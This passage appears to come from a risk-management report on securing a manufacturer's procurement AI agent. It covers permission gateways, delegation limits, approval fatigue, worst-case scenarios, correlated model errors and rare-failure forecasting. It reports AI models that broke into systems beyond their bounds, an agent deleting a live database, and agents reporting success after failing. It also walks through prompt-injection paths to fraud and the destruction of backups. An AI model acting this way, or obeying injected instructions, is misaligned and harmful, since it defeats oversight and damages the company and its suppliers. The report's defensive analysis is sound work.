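An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for example through human approval. This covers the bank-details fraud, since vendor records are a sensitive system and editing them changes state. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule's extension beyond data theft but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes any system that matters, so an agent without it could act only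 in a sandbox or somewhere similar. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading the rule is sound, but it depends on a team recognising which systems matter, and the manufacturer had overlooked its deployment pipeline for years.

The rule also leaves out harm that can occur without untrusted input. An agent that reads only the company's own purchase orders and makes payments has two of the properties, so the rule allows it to work unsupervised. It can still pay a $48,000 invoice four times if a confirmation arrives late. Meta states that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

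An attacker could also get around the rule if a team applies it carelessly. Suppose one agent reads supplier email and saves delivery notes, with no access to anything sensitive. A second agent reads those notes and makes payments. If the team treats the notes as trusted internal data, it will count only two properties in each agent, even though the two agents together connect a stranger's email to the payment system. Meta suggests filtering data by its original author, which would prevent this if each note were stored with its source.

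### KedgeFlow: permission for one exact action

An approval is worth little if the agent can change the request afterwards or use the approval twice. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, propose a system that ties each permission to a single exact request. It works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action with its target and all its details.
2. A service outside the agent checks the proposal against policy and evidence, then issues a signed grant for exactly that action.
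3. A gateway, which holds the credentials, checks that the agent's request matches the grant and marks the grant's single-use allowance as spent.
4. The gateway sends the request and records the result. If no answer comes back, it records the outcome as unknown and the allowance stays spent.

The last step would prevent the procurement agent's repeated payments. If a confirmation was late, the agent could ask the gateway to pay again, but its allowance would be gone. The company would then have to check with the bank whether the first payment went through.

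He and Yu tested the allowances by having 32 or 128 clients compete for each one. In 6,560 attempts, exactly one client obtained each of the 82 allowances. A better reason for confidence is that the shared database checks that an allowance is unspent and marks it as spent in one indivisible operation, so two clients can't both succeed. This holds only if nobody restores an older copy of the database. If the manufacturer recovered its gateway from last night's backup, allowances spent today could become usable again.

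Twelve further tests simulated attacks. The system did not issue a grant based on a forged approval in a tool's response, and the gateway rejected requests whose target or details had changed since approval. When 32 identical requests arrived together, only one took effect. A scripted component produced the malicious requests directly, so the results measure how well the boundary blocks such requests, not how often an attacker can fool a model.

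In one test with a deliberately over-permissive policy, KedgeFlow issued a valid grant for an undesirable change and carried it out. The same could happen to the manufacturer if a false bank account were already in the vendor records when the service checked the payment. KedgeFlow would ensure that the company paid exactly $48,000 only once, but the money would go to the false account. KedgeFlow also does not recognise two separate grants for the same invoice as duplicates, so the payment system still needs to reject repeated invoice numbers.

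The tests ran on one workstation with a mock target and a stand-in for the policy service. They show that the central mechanism works, but a company would have to connect it to real systems and close every other route to them. For example, a gateway for deployment jobs could be bypassed if the old service account could still start them directly.

### Bounded delegation: limits across a whole task

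KedgeFlow examines one action at a time. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, looks at what an agent has already done in the session and at what it may pass on to other agents. The system describes an agent's authority by the resources *R* it may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle and the combinations of actions *X* that it may not perform together. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's authority is

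(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

A new agent may do only what both the delegating agent's permissions and its own role allow, and it inherits every ban from either. Budgets limit things such as the number of irreversible actions. Whatever the delegating agent has already used counts against the new agent's budget, so an agent can't regain a used-up budget by delegating. Muruaga proves from these rules that the resources within reach never grow along a chain of delegation, though they may stay the same.

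The banned combinations address the weakness of checking actions one at a time. For example, an agent may read confidential files or send external email, but not both in one session. Muruaga used the public benchmark InjecAgent to check whether the system would block each attacker's tool. In AgentDojo, another public benchmark, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one, as if an attack had already fooled the model.

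| Benchmark and harm | Attack success without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, data or money sent out | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 60.4% consists of harmful actions that take a single permitted step, such as a payment to the wrong person by an agent that may make payments. No ban on combinations can stop these actions, so stopping them requires checking the details of each request. The 0% results also depend on the list of bans being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

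Attacks that span two sessions also get through, because the system keeps a separate history for each session. The manufacturer could ban the agent from changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier in the same session, but the fraud would still work if the false email arrived on Monday and the genuine invoice on Thursday. To close this serious gap, the company would have to attach the history to the supplier's record, for instance by blocking payments to any new account until someone has confirmed the account.

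### What permission systems assume about the attacker

Permission systems guard against different threats, and their designers don't always state which. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Six stated no threat model. Ten assumed a well-meaning but fallible agent that might be misled by a prompt injection or make something up, and six treated third-party tools as possible adversaries. All but one trusted both the agent and the company that provides it, and only one considered malicious users.

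It is reasonable to start by assuming that the procurement agent is honest but fallible, but this leaves out some of the harm already on the manufacturer's list. The insider who asks an agent to delete firewall logs is a malicious user. The Claude and OpenAI models that broke into real systems kept going despite having evidence that they were out of bounds, so a system that relies on the agent to report its actions honestly might not have stopped them.

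Five of the systems predict an agent's permissions from context, usually including the user's request, so the user doesn't have to write rules. This may work well when an employee types the request. When a supplier's email starts the run, the context includes text from outside the company, and the company should check whether that text can widen the agent's permissions. Before buying a permission system, the company can ask the vendor which of the company's own paths the system would still block if the agent, the user or a tool were hostile.

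### What the limits cost

Narrower authority makes agents less useful. In AgentDojo, Muruaga found that the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In the banking tasks, the closest to procurement, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% even with simulated approvals, a loss of about one in seven previously successful tasks. The simulation didn't count the time a real approver would spend. AGATE, which tracks where text came from, blocked some operations in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

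Limits don't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, though. In Sohail and Haider's 25 scenarios, the AI system completed 23 tasks with its limits and only 17 without them. The limits produced specific error messages, which helped the model correct its requests. Without the limits, it retried after vague errors or reported success when it had failed. Twenty-five trials of the researchers' own system are limited evidence, but the explanation is plausible and suggests a simple improvement, which is for gateways to return specific errors such as "invoice already paid" instead of "request denied".

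Human approval becomes less effective the more often it is required, because people who see too many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

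In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated check. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the automated check with synthetic attacks, and after improvements the check still missed 7% of them. A fixed payment limit doesn't have a miss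 rate of this kind. OpenAI would treat a model's review as advisory and never rely on it alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

Too many requests also lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its actions automatically. In 31, the request omitted important information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

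*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. A control that sends a reviewer five requests may protect better than one that sends 300, because the reviewer will still read all five. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and banning some altogether. It also recommends making mistakes reversible, so that people don't have to catch every problem in advance.

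At 15 invoices per working day, approving every payment would take the manufacturer about 3,750 decisions a year. Renewing the allowance takes 250, and if one in ten of its 1,200 suppliers changes banks each year, confirming the new accounts takes another 120. The total is about a tenth as many decisions. The 120 calls are also likely to be much more reliable than clicks on an approval button, because a clerk who calls the supplier on a number from the signed contract gets information that neither the agent nor the attacker controls.

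## Building worst-case scenarios

The manufacturer's five changes will take months and can't rule out every failure. An attack graph can show a path to the backups, but not how soon anyone would notice the damage or which customers would suffer. A scenario adds those details to a path. Nobody can rehearse hundreds of paths, so the team should choose about five that cause harm in different ways.

British emergency planners use reasonable worst-case scenarios. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines these as the worst plausible versions of a risk, after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes.

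### What a scenario contains

| Field | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Triggering event | What starts the failure, with or without an attacker |
| Path | The inputs, agents, tools and credentials that lead to the harm |
| Controls that must fail | Each safeguard on the path, and why it might not hold |
| Time before detection | When someone would notice, and what they would notice first |
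| Systems affected | Everything lost, including whatever staff need for the repair |
| Reversibility | What the company can restore, how fast, and what it has lost for good |
| Harm outside the company | The customers, suppliers and others who suffer |

The last field is easy to forget because the access path usually ends at one of the company's own systems.

Official guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence warns against descriptions that are too specific to assess and risks that have too little evidence behind them. "An outsider gets the procurement agent to start a deployment job" has about the right level of detail. "A forged email from one named supplier on a bank holiday" is too specific, and "a cyberattack" is too vague to test.

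### Severe, plausible and not just familiar

Every detail added to a worst-case scenario makes it less likely, though the scenario can be more convincing because each detail appears to explain the next. If a team adds three independent details that each have a 50% chance of being true, the scenario becomes an eighth as likely. The team should be able to support every step with a recorded permission, a test result or a similar incident elsewhere, and should test or remove any step without such support.

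A list that includes only past incidents is too narrow. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the helium flow was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. *Operational resilience* (2026), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, likewise warns that scenarios which once seemed implausible may now be more likely.

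The team can start from its highest-ranked systems and work out how it could lose each one, including in ways that have no precedent. It also needs people who will disagree with it. To avoid groupthink, the UK Government has experts from industry, charities and universities challenge its scenarios. The manufacturer could invite a plant engineer, a supplier and a security specialist from another company.

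The team should also record why it rejected a scenario. A company that dismissed one in 2025 because no AI model could break into a hardened network unaided would have had to reconsider it after AISI's tests in 2026. The British register estimates the likelihood of malicious events over two years and of other events over five, because malicious threats change faster. For the same reason, the manufacturer could review its attack scenarios more often than its accident scenarios.

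### Production and backups in one evening

Suppose the manufacturer makes pumps for hospitals and water companies, and has not yet made any of the five changes. The procurement agent still holds the old service account. The times and other details below are invented.

| Friday | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:10 p.m. | The agent reads an email in a known supplier's name and obeys an instruction hidden in it |
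| 6:15 p.m. | Using the service account, the agent starts a deployment job that overwrites production data and the backups |
| 6:40 p.m. | The order system stops, and an alert reaches the engineer on call |
| 6:55 p.m. | The job overwrites the last good backup |
| 7:10 p.m. | The engineer, who at first suspected a faulty software release, cancels the job |
| 8:30 p.m. | Staff try to restore the data and find that no good copy exists |

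The company appears to have five safeguards, but only the first has to malfunction for the worst case to happen. The first is the model and its filter, which fail to stop the false instruction. The pipeline's permission check works correctly and accepts a genuine account. The rule that a second engineer must approve each release doesn't cover jobs from service accounts. The alert works but comes too late, and the backups don't help because the pipeline can change them too.

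Sakharov defines the time available for protection as the interval between the start of a failure and the point at which a safeguard can no longer prevent the harm. In this scenario, that interval is 40 minutes, because the last good backup survives only that long after the job starts. The alert arrives 25 minutes into the job, and the engineer needs another 30 minutes to find the cause and cancel the job, so the response finishes 15 minutes too late.

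Slowing the damage would be more reliable than training the company's engineers to respond faster. If the backup system waited seven days before it deleted or overwrote anything, staff would have time to intervene. The pipeline must not be able to switch off that delay.

**Systems affected.** The company loses its orders, stock records and factory schedules, along with every backup. Staff need the pipeline to rebuild the production systems, but they have to shut it down while they investigate.

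**Reversibility.** Engineers can rebuild the software from source code in about two weeks. They can recover some orders from customers' emails and some payments from bank statements. They cannot recover the service histories of pumps already in use.

The harm extends outside the company. A hospital can't get a replacement part, and a water company has to run without a spare pump. Some of the manufacturer's 1,200 suppliers are small firms that can't easily wait two weeks for payment.

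The same damage could happen without an attacker. Someone might ask the agent to clear out old procurement files, and the agent might start a clean-up job on the wrong systems. The deletion of a live database at Replit makes this plausible, so the team should keep the scenario even if it finds a perfect email filter.

The five changes would close this path, but the team should then keep the scenario and rewrite the path. The most likely new path runs through an administrator whose login controls both the pipeline and the separate copy of the backups.

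### Four other ways to cause severe harm

| | Small fraudulent payments | Disclosure of records | Altered software | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A dishonest supplier bills for services nobody ordered | A false email asks for a comparison of suppliers' prices | An outsider manipulates the agent | A faulty sensor misleads a maintenance agent |
| Path | Invoice, agent, payment token | Email, agent, mailbox and vendor records, reply | Email, agent, service account, pipeline, customers' pumps | Sensor, agent, pump settings |
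| Controls that must fail | Invoice matching and the clerk's review | Limits on what the agent can read and send | Release tests and approval | The agent's limits and the pump's safety devices |
| Time before detection | Up to a year | Weeks, or never | Days | Minutes |
| Systems affected | Payments | Mailbox and vendor records | Every pump that installs the update | Pumps and pipework |
| Reversibility | Partial, if the supplier still has the money | None | Slow, with visits to each site | Staff can replace equipment but not undo injuries |
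| Harm outside | Little | All 1,200 suppliers | Customers and whoever relies on them | Nearby workers and water users |

The payment scenario is severe only because it lasts so long. The company normally pays 15 invoices worth about $90,000 each working day. Adding two false invoices of $1,500 each per day would increase that total by about 3%, which nobody is likely to notice, but over 250 working days they would cost $750,000. Calling the supplier to confirm its bank account wouldn't help, because the account belongs to the supplier. Someone has to confirm that the company received the service.

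Disclosure becomes more serious as records accumulate. A competitor could learn little from one supplier's price but could use 1,200 suppliers' prices to work out what every pump costs to make. The planned changes restrict the agent to one supplier's correspondence per task, but the harness's log may still collect the text of every task in one place, so it needs as much protection as the mailbox.

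In the third scenario, customers' pumps accept the altered software because the pipeline has signed it with the manufacturer's genuine key. A bad update can also cause harm without an attacker. The global IT outage of July 2024 began with one from the security company CrowdStrike, and the UK Government has since added "digital resilience failure" to its risk register.

The procurement agent has no connection to industrial equipment, so the fourth scenario concerns a maintenance agent the company might deploy later. The maintenance agent could raise the pressure in a pump to a dangerous level before anyone read an alert. Sakharov notes that very fast failures may require passive protection, which for a pump could be a mechanical relief valve that opens without software.

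Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives an idea of how severe such a failure might be. It describes an official scenario in which malware leaves a water company unable to monitor or control its systems. Recovery could take several months, and people could die. A single pump is a much smaller target, but altered software in many customers' pumps might cause harm closer to that scale.

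### Why controls fail together

Each of these scenarios requires several controls to fail, which is more likely than it may seem because controls often fail for the same reason. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, traces such failures to a cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause affect several components. The manufacturer can look for both. If a thief steals a password, for example, the theft is the cause, and the coupling factor is that the same password works on several systems.

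| What the controls share | What could happen | What fails together |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | A thief steals an administrator's login | Payment limits, alerts and the separate backup copy |
| One identity provider, the service that checks logins | It stops working, or an attacker takes it over | Approvals, revocation of access and the responders' own logins |
| One model that acts and checks | A forged invoice deceives it | The payment decision and its review |
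| A route from production to the backups | A destructive job uses it | Production and the means of restoring it |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies identity and logging as foundational controls because other controls depend on them. The manufacturer could keep emergency accounts that work without the identity provider, so staff can still respond when it fails. These accounts would need careful guarding because an attacker could use them too.

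#### The error in multiplying

Suppose tests show that each of two controls fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. Now suppose that a common cause defeats both controls in 4% of cases, and that each fails independently in 6.25% of the others. Each control still fails 10% of the time overall, because 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10. But Sakharov's formula for two barriers gives a joint failure rate of

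0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² ≈ 0.044, or 4.4%.

The assumption of independence understates the risk by a factor of more than four. The error grows if the company adds a third control with the same weakness:

| Controls that must all fail | If independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 4.4% |
| Three | 0.1% | 4.0% |

The third control appears to cut the risk tenfold but reduces it by less than a tenth. With only two controls, halving the common cause to 2% would lower the joint rate to about 2.4%.

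Engineers often describe this dependence with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. Here it is 0.4, because 4 of the 10 percentage points come from the common cause. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model for common causes in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

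Testing controls in pairs isn't enough, however, because the failure rates for pairs don't determine how often larger groups fail together. If each pair among three controls fails together 4.4% of the time, all three could fail together anywhere from 0% to 4.4% of the time. The team has to look for causes that affect the whole group.

Using different technology for each control helps only if the controls don't share something else, such as a data source. One false vendor record defeats both an invoice rule and an AI model if both use it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that even backup components with substantially different designs probably share an environment and maintenance practices.

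#### Using a second model as a check

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend redundant agents that check one another's outputs. This works well only if the second model tends to be right when the first is wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on a test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong options would also tempt people. The result is still evidence against assuming that a better model from another supplier will make different mistakes.

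Other tasks show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even among AI judges that came from different vendors and worked in different ways.

Taking a vote among models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about 0.003%, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

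The company may do better to let any one model stop a payment than to follow the majority. This would cause more false alarms, but a clerk can release a genuine payment later.

None of these studies tested invoice fraud. The manufacturer could give its agent and a checking model the same 200 forged invoices. Suppose each accepts 20, including 12 that both accept. The checker then misses 10% of all the forgeries, but 60% of those the agent accepts. Both miss 6% of the forgeries, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The US National Academies' report *Risk Analysis* (2024) recommends calculating a scenario's probability this way, with each step conditional on the earlier ones.

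### When many companies fail at once

One cause can also produce losses in many deployments or organisations at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) describes three ways this could happen with AI agents.

Some risks come from single points of failure. Three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of deployments, so at least one must supply more than a quarter. A flaw in that provider's models could quickly reach all its customers. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o more agreeable, but reversed the update a week later after many users found it sycophantic. Three cloud companies also provide roughly 60% of the computing services that agents run on.

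Separate deployments can also share a vulnerability. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injections that spread from agent to agent and attacks that bypass the safeguards of many models. A weakness in a common standard such as the Model Context Protocol could affect companies that use different providers.

The third source is interaction among agents. Trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another. Purchasing agents might similarly cause a shortage if a rumour of one led thousands of them to order the same part, even though each agent was acting sensibly for its own company.

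For the manufacturer, a plausible scenario begins with a model update that makes agents more likely to accept false claims of authorisation. Fraudsters find an email that exploits this and send it to hundreds of companies in the same week. The manufacturer's bank then has a queue of payments to recall, and the specialists the manufacturer would normally hire are already busy. An estimate of recovery time based on an incident at one company would be too optimistic.

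#### How strong the evidence is

Trout and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that such a failure would spread so far. Providers maintain several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup provider ready. Developers patch flaws quickly. As of July 2026, researchers had demonstrated universal vulnerabilities only in proof-of-concept attacks, and none had caused a major loss.

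Backup providers protect well against an outage but less well against errors that different models share. Fast updates shorten the time a flaw survives, but they can also deliver a bad change to everyone at once. The absence of a major loss so far is reassuring, but the record is short. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, so most of the exposure is new.

The 80% figure is also rough. Trout and colleagues apply it to deployments in one place and to the market in another, and the two may differ. They also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that depend on the same three providers. Agents are clearly concentrated among a few providers, but a company's plans shouldn't depend on the exact share.

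Many of the 37 authors work in insurance, including at QBE, Generali and Aon. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes one of the safety standards that the paper compares. Insurers benefit if companies see AI risk as serious and insurable. Other authors come from universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the paper includes evidence against the concern it raises, so it is more than a sales document.

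Existing insurance may not cover this scenario. Trout and colleagues report that insurers control accumulation risk with low limits and exclusions, such as those for large outages at model providers. The manufacturer should check its policy before assuming that an insurer would pay.

### Testing a scenario

The easiest test to run is a tabletop exercise. The people who would respond to the incident meet, and a facilitator reveals the Friday timeline one event at a time. They have to say who can cancel a deployment job at 6:40 p.m., which login that person would use, and who would call the hospital. This often exposes missing permissions, but it shows only what people believe they could do.

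Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes operational resilience tips* (2024) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority expected firms to move from desk-based tests towards ones that produce empirical data, and that the regulator found limited evidence that firms were testing their response plans.

In a controlled trial, the manufacturer would have the agent start a job in an isolated copy like those it uses to test attack paths, then measure how long staff take to notice the job, cancel it and restore the data. Sakharov warns that a successful test of one part doesn't show that the whole protective function works. For instance, an alert may reach the engineer promptly, but the engineer may lack permission to cancel the job.

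The FCA requires firms to set an impact tolerance, the longest disruption they can allow before it could cause intolerable harm. Suppose the manufacturer sets its tolerance for supplying hospital parts at three days. In a trial, it restores two terabytes in four hours. At that rate, its full 40 terabytes would take 80 hours, which is eight hours over the tolerance without counting the time to rebuild accounts and check the data.

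The FCA's *Operational resilience* guidance for firms recommends making tests harder in steps, by removing more resources for longer. The manufacturer might use four rounds:

| Round | Unavailable | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production | Four hours |
| 2 | Production and the pipeline | Two days |
| 3 | Production, the pipeline and every backup except the separate copy | One week |
| 4 | Everything in round 3, plus the identity provider | One week |

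The company should keep running rounds until its plan fails. According to *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*, the law firm HFW's summary of the 2026 review, some firms claimed they could recover from every scenario without evidence that the scenarios they tested were severe enough. If the manufacturer's staff fail round 4 because they can't log in to the separate backup account, they have found a common cause of failure that the five changes didn't remove.

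## Estimating how often rare failures occur

The manufacturer's exercises show how well it would recover from a disaster, but not how often to expect one. The simplest way to estimate that frequency is to run the agent many times and count the failures. The count will usually be zero for the most severe failures, but this is weaker evidence that they are rare than it seems.

### What a clean test shows

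Suppose the procurement agent handles 3,000 test invoices without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

A 0.1% failure rate would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million actions. The agent pays about 3,750 invoices a year, so the test's lack of failures is consistent with anywhere from zero to nearly four bad payments a year. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the company would need three million trials without a failure.

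Tests also can't show which of two models is safer if neither model fails. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. The original and fine-tuned models each typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that the training had helped.

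Repeated runs are often less independent than they look. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 emails with 100 runs each, and the outcome depends mostly on the email, the test provides little more information than 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10%.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close the agent came to failing on the other inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to forecast failures at a scale nobody has tested. Their method has six steps:

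1. For each test input, estimate the probability *p* that the model fails on it. This means running the model many times on the same input, or reading the probability of one particular output directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability into a score, *t* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier input.
3. Keep the ten highest scores.
4. For each of them, estimate *S*(*t*), the share of all inputs that score above *t*. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
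5. Fit a straight line, log *S*(*t*) = *at* + *b*.
6. Extend the line to the scale of deployment. For *n* inputs, set *S*(*t*) to 1/*n*, solve for *t* and convert it back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*t*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of *S* is nearly a straight line at high enough scores.

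Suppose the manufacturer tests 1,000 supplier emails, and the line through the ten highest scores has *a* = −8 and *b* = −22.4:

| Share of emails with a higher score | Score *t* | Chance of failure at that score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.94 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 2% | Forecast |

The riskiest of the next 100,000 emails should therefore have about a 2% chance of making the agent fail, roughly 20 times the highest chance in the test. Less risky emails matter too, because there are so many of them. If 100,000 emails have an average failure chance of 0.001%, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

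#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The team used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the results for much larger sets, on two Claude models and their base versions. For comparison, they fitted a simpler curve, a log-normal distribution, to all the test scores. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

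| Quantity forecast | Average error of the tail line | Average error of the log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Since the average error was a factor of about 50, some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The tail line gave forecasts that were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

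A second experiment was a little closer to agents at work. The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that these answers may be a poor guide to what a model does with real tools.

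### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the method's errors come from. For the highest score in deployment,

forecast − actual score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise comes from drawing a small test set at random. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from the scale of the model's scores, and with ten scores it makes the forecast slightly too high on average. The other two terms depend on the shape of the model's tail. The forecast can be too high or too low if the real tail bends away from the straight line, and it will be too low if deployment contains a risky kind of input that the test set missed.

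Suppose one supplier email in 5,000 contains a forged thread in which the treasurer appears to approve a payment, and the agent fails on half of those emails. A test set of 1,000 emails has an 82% chance of containing no forged threads. The next 100,000 emails will contain about 20, and the agent will probably fail on about ten of them. The manufacturer's line predicts that the riskiest of those 100,000 emails will have a 2% chance of causing a failure, but the true figure is 50%.

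A better curve would not help, because the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary emails. If the agent's behaviour on those is unrelated to its behaviour on forged threads, no method that uses only ordinary emails can predict the failures. The upper limit on the failure rate from a test with no failures does allow for kinds of input the test missed, as long as the test emails are a random sample of the real ones. With 1,000 trials, that limit is 0.3%, far above the 0.01% that the forged threads add to the failure rate.

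Schwarzer and Niekum also checked the forecast on 85,601 real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, scoring the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 test prompts, the actual highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These factors come from a very small test set and from the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst, so they show how large the error can get rather than its usual size. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

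#### Training a model to fit the forecast

They address this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This training could also make the forecast accurate by making the model more dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leaked secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore keeps only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

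In the main language test, a small model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training with the method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, or the error itself roughly eightfold. Ordinary safety training and a correction to the forecast each cut the squared error less than sixfold. In a simple game where an agent has to avoid traps, the method did about as well as ordinary training, with a 14-fold cut compared with 15-fold. When a correction was added to both, the method did better, with a 52-fold cut compared with 26-fold.

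In the first attempts on real toxic prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly printed asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence. A version of the method that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on these prompts and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets. The resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

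The conditions in these tests were very different from those facing an agent with a payment token. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, the language scores depended on a single word or word fragment, and the main test sets were artificial. The new inputs were of the same kinds as the training inputs. If nobody includes forged threads in the training set, the method cannot fix the agent's behaviour on them. A company that rents its model from a provider may not be able to retrain it.

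### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making failures frequent enough to count and then correcting for it. The tester builds a less safe version of the model, runs that version, and gives each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = average of [*p*(output) ÷ *q*(output)] over all runs, counting only failures

Here *p* is the probability of that output under the real model and *q* is its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the real agent fails once in 10,000 runs. The tester makes a version in which every kind of failure is 1,000 times as likely, so it fails once in ten. In 500 runs it fails about 50 times, and each failure counts as *p*/*q*, or 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In 500 runs of the real agent, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

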